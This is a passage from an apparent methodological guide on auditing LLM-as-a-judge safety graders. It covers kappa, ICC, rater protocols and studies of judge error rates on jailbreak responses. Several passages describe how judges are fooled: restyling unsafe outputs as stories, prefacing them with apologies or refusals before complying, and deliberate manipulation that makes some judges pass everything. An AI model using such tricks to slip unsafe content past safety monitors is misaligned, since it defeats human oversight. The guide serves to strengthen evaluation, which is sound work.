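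The interval is wide because nearly all the information comes from about 15 outputs. A typical sample would contain seven unsafe outputs that the judge flagged, five that it missed, three false alarms and 485 outputs that everyone calls safe. Kappa would be 0.74 if the judge had flagged two of the five it missed, and 0.49 if it had missed two more.

J is no more precise, because the sample contains only about 12 unsafe outputs. Catching seven of 12 is consistent with a true sensitivity from 32% to 81%. AC1 has a narrow interval, about 0.97 to 0.995 by the variance formula in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020), but that interval includes 0.976, the AC1 of a judge that never flags anything.

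These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of outputs. Klein explains that uncertainty from the choice of raters can be calculated separately by leaving out one rater at a time, but this requires at least three raters. One judge and one set of reference labels count as only two, so the auditor cannot estimate how much kappa would change with different raters.

### How many labels kappa needs

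Rearranging the standard error gives the number of labels needed for a chosen margin of error:

n = (1.96 / margin)² × observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)²

For a margin of 0.10 in the running case, the auditor would need about 3,250 random labels, or about 2,450 after adjusting for the list's size of 10,000. That is roughly five times the budget. If half the outputs were unsafe and the judge had the same error rates, about 250 labels would be enough.

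Published sample-size tables can therefore mislead an auditor. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee replacements, took its sample size from a table in *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005). The table gave 59 as the number of scans needed to test kappa against a value of 0.50 with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of the planned size. In the running case, a random sample of 59 outputs would contain one or two unsafe ones on average and would have a 24% chance of containing none, in which case kappa would be zero or impossible to calculate.

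To choose a sample size for estimating kappa, an auditor needs rough estimates of the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates, perhaps from a small pilot. If the required sample is too large to collect, it makes more sense to report kappa with its wide interval than to present it as a pass or fail.

### The Landis and Koch labels

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". According to Honda and Ohyama, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but still thought them useful.

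The running case's kappa of 0.63 counts as "substantial", but the interval from 500 labels covers all four of those bands. Klein describes a stricter method, also due to Gwet, which estimates the probability that kappa falls in each band and adds the probabilities from the highest band down until the total passes 95%. With a standard error of 0.13, the probabilities are about 9% for "almost perfect", 50% for "substantial" and 37% for "moderate". The total passes 95% only at "moderate", so the auditor can claim at most moderate agreement.

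The label would not be a good guide even if kappa were precise. Researchers who use Krippendorff's alpha conventionally regard 0.67 as acceptable and 0.80 as good, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector. Alpha is also 0.63 in the running case, so agreement labelled "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale falls short of acceptable by this convention. Neither scale reflects how serious a missed failure would be. A judge that misses 41% of unsafe outputs may be adequate for comparing drafts of a model but not for deciding whether to release one. The radiology paper also warns that the Landis and Koch labels do not fit AC1, so a developer should not describe an AC1 of 0.98 as "almost perfect".

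### Agreement on numerical scores

Some judges give scores instead of verdicts. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = variation between outputs / (variation between outputs + variation between graders + residual variation)

This version measures absolute agreement, so the ICC falls if one judge always gives two points more than another, even though an ordinary correlation would still be perfect. The ICC for the average of k graders divides the last two terms by k, so a panel's ICC is higher than a single grader's.

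Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC to test whether the grading scale affects agreement between humans and judge models. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in their range. The ICC between the average human and the average judge was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

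This ranking is suggestive at most. With 150 items, the margin of error on an ICC of 0.85 is about 0.05, although the comparison between scales is somewhat firmer than that because they all used the same items. The best scale also varied by benchmark. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language and the closest of the six to a safety evaluation, the ICC was 0.86 on 0–5 and 0.83 on the other two, a difference well within the margin of error for 25 items. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 was best. All the judges were older models. An auditor should check agreement on the scale the developer used, rather than assume that a check on another scale applies.

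Pooling different tasks can also hide poor agreement. On the 0–5 scale, the judge panel's ICC was 0.944 over all 150 items, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval, a test of summaries. The panel ICCs are for average scores, not for a single grader's scores. The human panel's 0.957 is for the average of 12 people, and by the formula above, the ICC for one person would be about 0.65.

The ICC depends on how varied the outputs are, much as kappa depends on the failure rate. On MT-Bench, average human and judge scores on the 0–5 scale differed by 8.5% of the scale's range, and the ICC was 0.52. On STS-B, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the difference was larger (10.2%), but the ICC was 0.91 because the items varied much more. In a safety evaluation where nearly every output deserves the lowest score, the ICC could be low even if the judge were rarely far off. Li, Zhao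 and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average difference as well.

For planning, a standard approximation gives the number of outputs that k graders must all score:

n = 1 + 2 × 1.96² × (1 − ICC)² × [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]² / [k(k − 1) × margin²]

To measure an expected ICC of 0.8 to within 0.10, two graders would need to score about 51 outputs, and five graders about 29. If the expected ICC were 0.6, two graders would need about 159. These are minimums, because the formula assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped and safety scores tend to cluster at the bottom of the scale. Graders can also have a good ICC and still disagree about which outputs fail. If the developer counts scores of 5 or more as unsafe, the auditor should also convert the scores to safe or unsafe verdicts and calculate sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off.

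### Exact match, repeat consistency and bias

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent test of judges, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where judges and human experts chose the better of two answers or called a tie, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its exact-match rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an exact-match rate of 85%.

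Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. If chance agreement among three options is about one-third, as they suggest, an 85% match rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their exact-match rate leaves out comparisons that the humans called a tie, while their kappa includes them. The running case has a similar gap, between 98.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.63, but there it arises because one class is so rare that chance agreement is very high. An auditor should check that two measures cover the same outputs before interpreting the difference between them.

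Agreement on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 had nearly equal kappas on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.31 and 0.61). A judge's published agreement with humans is therefore weak evidence of how it will grade unsafe outputs.

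The study also shows why a judge's agreement with itself is weak evidence that it grades well. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent between runs of the judges tested, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. When Norman and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders, its share of first-position choices was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. High consistency does not imply bias, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 with a bias of under four points.

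Position bias does not arise when a judge grades one output at a time, as in the running case, but other consistent errors do. High repeat consistency can't rule them out, and neither can agreement between different judges when they make the same errors.

### Choosing outputs to estimate agreement

When labels are very scarce, choosing outputs carefully may give a better estimate of agreement than choosing at random. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other judge models as stand-ins for humans. Their method has four steps:

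1. Several other models score every output, and the program calculates how well the judge under test agrees with them overall.
2. The program draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget.
3. It keeps the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure.
4. Humans label that subset, and the judge's agreement with them on it becomes the estimate.

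Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and it needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. However, it had a lower error than random selection in only 54% of individual trials. The advantage was largest with five labels. With 50 labels, the method had the lower error in slightly under half of individual trials for both the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha, though its average error was still lower in most settings.

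Unell and colleagues tested the method on ordered scores, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels, and not on rare yes-or-no failures. The method also assumes that if the models' agreement on a subset is typical, human agreement on it is too. If all the models miss the same kind of unsafe output, a subset that contains none of those outputs may look representative. The ordinary interval for a random sample does not apply, because the other models' scores influenced which outputs the humans saw. The method could help a developer check a new judge with few human labels, but an auditor with 500 labels and a 2% failure rate has little reason to use it instead of random selection.

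## Getting reference labels from human raters

Sensitivity, specificity and kappa all treat the reference labels as correct. But those labels come from people, who misread outputs, apply rules inconsistently and sometimes disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### From rubric to final label

The rubric turns the developer's written definition of "unsafe" into rules that a rater can apply to a single output. It needs to cover borderline cases, especially outputs that refuse part of a request and fulfil the rest. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) had two team members label 240 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. After settling their disagreements, the two raters had labelled 74 responses safe, 58 harmful and 108 ambiguous. The unsafe share is therefore 24% if ambiguous responses count as safe and 69% if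 they count as unsafe. Ordinary outputs would probably be ambiguous less often, because the sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed.

The auditor should write the rubric without looking at the judge's verdicts. For *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark for chatbot behaviour that may encourage emotional dependence, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) revised their rubrics until the verdicts of their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched their own reading. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but in an audit it could make the judge look more accurate than it is, because some of the rubric's rules would have been fitted to its verdicts.

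A pilot on perhaps 30 to 50 outputs can show where the rubric doesn't work. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and had graders decide whether the model acknowledged the gap or answered too confidently. Of the 33 distinct prompts in the human-rated sample, 14 were still answerable, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks to which the criterion didn't really apply. A pilot would probably have caught both problems.

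Raters then practise on outputs with agreed labels and take a test. The practice and test outputs stay out of the audit. The test needs plenty of unsafe outputs, because a rater who called everything safe would score well on a random sample. On a test with 50 unsafe and 50 safe outputs, a rater who catches 45 of the unsafe ones could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 79% to 96%, and one who makes no mistakes on the safe ones could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a rater would have to label about 300 safe outputs without a mistake. The test can therefore screen out poor raters, but it can't establish that the others are accurate enough when failures are rare.

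Hiding the judge's verdict from raters prevents anchoring, a drift towards a suggested answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but did not test experts. However, in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. Still, anchoring would hide the errors that the audit is looking for. If raters deferred to the judge on half of the unsafe outputs it had passed, the audit would find only half of the judge's misses. The auditor should also mix flagged and unflagged outputs, since a batch containing only unflagged outputs would reveal the verdicts.

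Raters need to see the prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), one rater labelled 105 responses without seeing the requests that had produced them. The judge gave the same label to only five of the 27 responses that the rater labelled "safe help", meaning limited assistance with a safe alternative. A later AI-assisted review of the other 22 supported the rater's label in 12 cases but not in seven others, and the remaining three were hard to settle without the original request. If two people had graded each response independently, at least some of the rater's mistakes would have shown up as disagreements between people instead of counting as errors by the judge.

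When two raters disagree, an adjudicator chooses the final label and cites the rule that decides it. The adjudicator should not know which label matches the judge's. It helps if each rater has recorded a short reason and a supporting excerpt, as Gupta and Tanwisuth required, so that the adjudicator can check the arguments and not just count votes. The judge's labels can be useful later. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw a model's labels only after making their own first judgements, and several times the model had found examples that people had missed.

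The auditor should keep every original vote alongside the final label, because final labels alone don't show how often the raters first agreed. In Park and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on 80% of responses and then reconciled all 47 of their differences, so the final labels show no disagreement.

### How far people agree on safety labels

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) had the highest agreement among these studies. Three people judged whether models had helped with or refused requests related to research misconduct.

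| Study | Outputs and raters | Agreement between people | Agreement of judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrasyab | 50 medical responses, two independent clinicians | 74%, kappa 0.47 | Kappa 0.26 to 0.55, depending on judge and clinician |
| Park and colleagues | 240 jailbreak responses, two raters, three categories | 80%, kappa 0.70 | 67% to 78% of the 132 unambiguous responses |
| Huang and colleagues | 90 chatbot responses, six raters, two per response | 89%, kappa 0.76 | 87%, kappa 0.71 |
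| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 997 responses, three raters | 91% to 93%, kappa 0.85 to 0.89 | 91% to 92% with the majority label, kappa 0.86 to 0.87 |

These figures depend heavily on the sample. Meguimtsop and colleagues drew 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request, and three of the 1,000 were failed generations. All three raters agreed on 98% of responses to legitimate requests and 94% of responses to the most disguised ones, but on only 77% of responses to less disguised requests, labelled "Covert". They agreed on 80% of responses to the most blatant requests, so disguise alone doesn't explain the difference. Agreement was probably lower for the "Covert" and most blatant requests because those two groups often sought advice or an opinion on a questionable plan, while the others asked for a specific piece of text. Raters can more easily tell whether a model wrote the text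 than whether its advice amounted to help.

The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study differed more systematically. The first accepted 52% of the 50 responses and the second accepted 70%. They disagreed on 13, and the published rates imply that the second clinician accepted 11 of those that the first rejected. Careless mistakes would have fallen more evenly in both directions, so the clinicians were probably applying different standards.

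The choice of clinician as the reference also affects how lenient the judges appear. All four judges accepted more responses (66% to 84%) than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Afrasyab served as the third rater and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 responses, so the majority labels nearly matched the stricter clinician's. A third rater who shared the more lenient clinician's view would have moved the majority labels toward that view.

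### When a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

Developers often argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had three people and two judges score 80 reasoning traces and final answers for 20 kinds of harm. On final answers, kappa averaged 0.74 between a judge and a person and 0.68 between two people. They concluded that the judges were a reliable proxy for human safety judgements.

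The argument assumes that each grader is as accurate on unsafe outputs as on safe ones, and that graders make their errors independently. Two people who are each right 90% of the time would then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of outputs. A judge that was right 95% of the time would agree with each of them on 86% of outputs, and one that was right 80% of the time would agree with each on 74%. A judge could agree with each person as often as the two people agree with each other only if it was at least as accurate as they are.

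The first assumption fails in the running case. Suppose each rater catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Two raters would agree on 97.6% of outputs, and the judge would agree with each rater on 97.4%, even though the judge misses 41% of unsafe outputs and each rater misses 10%. Kappa shows a larger difference, at 0.61 between raters and 0.48 between judge and rater, but with a random sample of 500 outputs, each value would have a margin of error of more than 0.2.

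An easy or mixed sample can also hide a judge's weakness. Across Meguimtsop and colleagues' whole sample, pairs of people agreed on 92% of responses and GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 91%. On the difficult "Covert" requests, the share of unanimous labels implies that pairs of people agreed on about 85%, while GPT-5.5 matched the majority on only 78%. In a second study by Huang and colleagues, with 20 responses for each of nine kinds of behaviour, people agreed with each other on 87% of responses overall and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 82%. On flattery, people agreed with each other on 90% of responses, but the judge agreed with them on only 70%. Figures based on 20 responses are rough, although two other judges also did badly on flattery, at 65% each.

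In Li, Hou and colleagues' comparison, graders scored each of the 80 samples for all 20 harms, which produced 1,600 scores. Many of those scores were presumably easy, since an answer about making a weapon probably has nothing to do with election interference or software piracy. The scores are also not independent, because they come from only 80 texts.

The second assumption fails when people and judges make the same mistakes, because they then agree on the wrong grade. Adding judges may not help. Afrasyab's four judges unanimously accepted 31 responses, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of them and the other clinician about a sixth.

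*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the argument into a statistical test:

1. Several people and the judge label the same outputs.
2. The auditor sets one person's labels aside and calculates how often the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often the reverse is true.
3. The judge beats that person if the person's advantage is significantly smaller than a chosen margin, ε, which allows for the judge being cheaper.
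4. The auditor repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

This test is also weak when failures are rare. In the running case, with three raters as accurate as those above and a margin of ten percentage points, a judge that never flagged anything would pass. Each rater's advantage over it would be only about 0.8 points, because nearly all outputs are safe.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) instead compares agreement within an all-human panel to agreement within a panel that includes a model, so it can be used when different people label different outputs. About 100 labelled items are often enough, according to the paper, but 100 random outputs from the running case would contain only two or three unsafe ones. The paper also warns that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with people, and that a pass means little if the people agree poorly with each other.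 An auditor should therefore compare the judge with individual raters separately for unsafe and safe outputs, and for each type of failure with enough labels.

### Why every apparent miss needs a second review

Suppose the auditor re-grades 400 unflagged outputs. In the running case, 1% of unflagged outputs are unsafe (98 of 9,800), so the sample should contain about four real misses and 396 safe outputs. If raters wrongly call 1% of the safe outputs unsafe, they add about four false misses. Scaling the eight apparent misses up to all 9,800 unflagged outputs would give an estimated failure rate of about 3.4% instead of 2.4%.

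Overlooking unsafe outputs matters much less here. Raters who overlook 10% of them would lose, on average, only 0.4 of the four real misses.

The probability that an apparent miss is real is:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 48%

About half of the apparent misses are therefore mistakes, whereas only about one in 1,000 of the outputs the rater called safe is actually unsafe. So a second rater who doesn't know the first label should review every apparent miss, which adds only about eight reviews. If an output counts as a miss only when both raters call it unsafe, and their errors are independent, the expected number of false misses falls from four to 0.04.

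Reviewing only the positives leaves a bias, because the second review can remove misses but never add any. If two raters each catch 90% of unsafe outputs, both would catch only 81% of the real misses, or 3.2 of the four. An adjudicator could restore the misses that the second rater wrongly rejected, but not the 10% that the first rater overlooked. Every apparent miss is a disagreement with the judge, so any label that the review changes moves towards the judge's verdict, which favours the developer.

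Checking a random sample of 50 "safe" labels would do little to measure this bias, since the sample would contain an average of 0.05 overlooked failures. A better method would be to plant some known unsafe outputs among the 400 and count how many the first raters catch. The planted outputs should be as subtle as the failures the judge actually misses, or the raters will look more sensitive than they are.

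### More raters or more outputs

A majority vote among three raters reduces both kinds of error if the raters err independently. With the same error rates as before:

sensitivity = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

false alarm rate = 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.03%

Over 400 unflagged outputs, the expected number of false misses would fall from four to about 0.1. But collecting three votes per output triples the number of verdicts needed. The table compares ways to allocate 400 individual verdicts to unflagged outputs when 1.00% of those outputs are truly unsafe.

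| Method | Outputs graded | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per output | 400 | 1.89% | 0.68 points |
| Three raters per output, majority vote | 133 | 1.00% | 0.86 points |
| One rater, then two more for each apparent miss, majority vote | 385 | 0.91% | 0.48 points |

The last method is best overall. Its estimate is slightly too low on average, for the reason given above, but it covers almost as many outputs as single grading and removes nearly all the false alarms. It works well only if the first rater is fairly sensitive. If raters caught only 70% of unsafe outputs, the average estimate would fall to about 0.66%. It is still worthwhile to have two raters grade every output in a random subset, to measure agreement between them.

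Extra votes don't correct errors that raters share. If half of the 1% false alarm rate came from a badly worded rule that everyone misread the same way, a majority vote would still leave about two false misses in 400 outputs. The remedy is to rewrite the rule and grade the affected outputs again.

### Estimating rater errors without a correct label

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Latent-class models instead treat the true label as hidden, or latent, and estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of votes. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts with provisional labels, such as majority votes, and calculates each rater's sensitivity and specificity against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

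For each output, the program begins with the odds implied by the overall failure rate. It multiplies them by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each "unsafe" vote and by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for each "safe" vote. Take three raters with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and an unflagged output that two of them call unsafe:

odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 90 × 90 × (0.10 / 0.99) = 8.3

This gives a probability of 89%. If one of the two "unsafe" votes came from a rater who wrongly flags 5% of safe outputs, the probability would be 62%. A majority vote would give the same label in both cases.

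Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough to estimate error rates if they both grade two groups of outputs with different failure rates. The two verdicts can combine in four ways, and the four shares must add up to one, so each group gives three independent proportions. Two groups therefore give six observed numbers for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two failure rates. One group would give only three numbers for five unknowns. The method also assumes that each grader has the same error rates in both groups.

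An auditor could apply this to two human raters, with flagged and unflagged outputs as the groups, since the groups' failure rates differ (70% and 1%). But the unsafe outputs that the judge didn't flag are probably subtler than the ones it flagged, so raters may miss a larger share of them.

Both methods, in their basic form, assume that graders' errors are independent given an output's true label. Suppose 400 unflagged outputs include four unsafe ones, and two raters both find those four but also mislabel the same four safe outputs as unsafe. The raters never disagree, so the model would classify all eight outputs as unsafe and estimate that both raters are perfect. Using the judge as an additional rater carries the same risk if it tends to make the same mistakes as people. Even with independent errors, the model would have to estimate each rater's sensitivity on unflagged outputs from about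 four unsafe ones. For an audit of this size, second reviews and careful adjudication are more dependable.

### Disagreement about the standard

Majority votes and latent-class models both assume that each output has one correct label and that anyone who disagrees with it has made an error. That assumption may not hold for Afrasyab's two clinicians, who could each have applied their own standard consistently while disagreeing about how cautious a medical answer should be.

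Adjudicators can often tell whether a rater made a slip or applied a different standard by asking for reasons. A rater who overlooked a sentence will usually change the label when someone points it out, while a rater with a different standard will defend it. The adjudicator should record whether each disagreement came from a slip, an unclear rule or a difference in standards, because more training may fix slips but not differing standards.

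When the audit tests a developer's claim, the applicable standard is the one in the developer's written definition. If the definition doesn't cover a case, the auditor should ask for a ruling before either side knows how it would affect the failure rate, and then apply it to every output. If the disagreement remains, a separate failure rate under each standard is more informative than an average. The two clinicians judged 48% and 30% of the responses unacceptable, so an average of 39% would match neither standard.

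Sometimes the definition depends on people's perspectives, for example if it covers remarks that members of a particular community would find demeaning. A majority vote across all raters would then mostly reflect the views of whichever group supplied the most raters. *AltRA-Test* recommends separate tests for each group in such cases. When estimating the failure rate, the auditor should also recruit enough raters from each relevant group and report each group's results separately.

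## How judge models and programmatic checkers err

A programmatic checker should give the same verdict every time it grades the same output. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, re-ran its checker on all 1,210 submissions, and every verdict stayed the same. Judge models are less consistent. *Veritas* (2026) audited the graders in several agent benchmarks and found that the judge for one of them, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

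Where a programmatic checker's rule differs from what the developer meant by "unsafe", the checker misgrades every time. A judge model also makes consistent errors, but it makes random ones too.

### What repeated calls can fix

Suppose the developer in the running case calls the judge K times on each output and flags the output if more than half of the calls do. If each call flags the output with probability p, independently of the others, then:

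probability of a majority flag = sum of C(K, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(K − k) over every k above K/2

Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of K. As K grows, the result approaches 1 if p is above one-half and 0 if p is below it.

The judge's 58.8% sensitivity could arise in two ways. Its errors might be random, so that each call has a 58.8% chance of flagging any given unsafe output. Or it might flag 150 of the 238 unsafe outputs on 90% of calls and the other 88 on only 5%, perhaps because those 88 are in a language it handles poorly. Voting over repeated calls on the same output can distinguish these cases, which a single call can't do.

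| Calls per output | Sensitivity if errors are random | Sensitivity if errors are mostly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 73% | 63% |
| 101 | 96% | 63% |

In the second case, voting corrects the occasional errors on the 150 outputs but makes the misses on the other 88 permanent. Voting can also make false alarms more frequent. If the judge flags a particular safe output on 60% of calls, a majority vote over 11 calls will flag it 75% of the time.

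Real judges seem closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors in repeated votes by the same judge at 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the model. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, and allowing for the correlation reduced the error to less than one point. The 11 repeats in Yagubyan's experiment likewise recovered only the judge's usual verdict, which could still be wrong.

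To check whether voting across repeated judge calls is worth paying for, an auditor can run the judge several times on each of a few hundred outputs and count how many outputs get different verdicts. If few do, most of the judge's errors are consistent and more calls won't help. This check requires no human labels.

### Style and apologies

Some consistent errors come from features of an output unrelated to safety. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four trained judges on 100 responses, half of them unsafe, then had another model rewrite the responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, but the judges' verdicts changed. When the responses read like stories, the judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 36% of the unsafe ones instead of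 12%. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but flagged 18% of the safe responses instead of 12%. With only 50 responses in each class, a change of a few points could easily be chance, but the HarmBench judge's 12 extra misses are unlikely to be.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 prompted judges on which of two responses was safer. In one test the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the response with the apology, while Command R tended to choose the one without it. In a more realistic test, with responses from different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently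 harder to mislead.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily misled. The apology result still matters for a judge that grades one output at a time, because a model can open with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. An auditor should compare how often the judge misses unsafe outputs that open with a refusal and how often it misses those that don't. Deliberate manipulation can mislead judges more than ordinary variation in style does. Eiras and colleagues found that it could make some judges pass every unsafe response.

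### The same judge on different outputs

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench judge and three small general-purpose models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. By majority vote, the annotators labelled about 45% of the responses harmful. The published figures imply that the judges would have reported very different rates.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share flagged |
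|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge (trained) | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (prompted) | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (prompted) | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Gao did not tune the prompt, and the three prompted models are far weaker than those a developer would use in late 2026. The table therefore doesn't show that prompted judges in general miss most failures, but it is a reason to test a judge's sensitivity.

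The trained judge looks good here partly because nearly half the responses were harmful. Its precision and sensitivity imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If it had the same error rates in the running case, where only 2.38% of outputs are unsafe, its precision would be about 13%.

But a third study shows that its error rates also vary. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the responses harmful.

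| Study | Responses | Harmful responses that the HarmBench judge missed | Harmless responses that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 | 2.6% | 16% |
| Eiras and colleagues (original style) | 100 | 12% | 22% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 | 44% | 0.6% |

At least 14 of the judge's 21 misses in the last study were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The three studies also used different criteria for what counts as harmful, so some of the variation comes from the reference labels.

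A judge's error rates can differ between two versions of the same system. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, graded 855 pairs of responses from AI agents with and without stored memories. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses without memory and 16.5% of those with it. Memory raised the unsafe rate by 11 percentage points according to the human labels, but by 20 according to the judge. An auditor who assumed equal error rates in both conditions would have expected the judge to understate the difference.

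### Evidence on current judges

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked a GPT-5.4-mini grader against human labels on 600 attempted jailbreaks, which covered weapons and cyberattacks. The grader flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. This difference is partly by design, because a response counted as a success only if its scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content all passed their thresholds. The miss rate varied by subject, from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

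The true miss rate may be higher than 23.6%. Timm and colleagues gave a second review only to responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. This review could remove apparent errors but not reveal new ones, and it lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Two-thirds of the sample was also balanced between flagged and unflagged responses, which makes misses look rarer than they are if most responses in the full test were unflagged.

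In *DailySafe* (2026), a test built around everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations. The published figures do not separate misses from false alarms, so the 31 errors could have changed the failure rate by anything from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. *CheckerBench* (2026) gives the full breakdown for Claude Opus 5 on 600 yes-or-no judgements about code analysis. The judge missed 21 of the 332 positives and wrongly marked 23 of the 268 negatives as positive. Its total of 334 positives was close to the correct 332, even though more than 7% of its judgements were wrong.

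Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, judges from the Grok and Gemini families missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while another judge did the opposite. *aipsy-judge* (2026) concludes that none of three frontier models reliably graded the psychological safety of mental-health conversations, but it compared them with a single psychologist's judgments, and the paper promotes its own judge.

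Routine outputs are easier for judge models to grade. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found that GPT-5-Nano, a small model, matched human safety labels on 92% of 16,422 items in one standard dataset and 93% of 11,708 in another.

### Accuracy near chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The research team sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and with four jailbreak methods. A screening judge, StrongREJECT, graded the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. Paid annotators, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled 4,272 of these, and the team labelled the other 2,370. The team reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

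The team then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench judge and Llama Guard 3, on a subset of 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged between 53% and 57% (the paper gives both figures). Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. On responses from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

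Agreement between the judges was not a reliable sign that a grade was correct. On several of the 100 requests, they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three judges had all misgraded a response, the fourth usually did too, in one case 83% of the time.

These results come from responses that were harder to grade than usual, so they do not mean that judges grade ordinary outputs at random. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages and prints 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The rest were harmless responses that one judge had already misgraded as harmful. Plain refusals, which almost any judge would mark as harmless, had been screened out.

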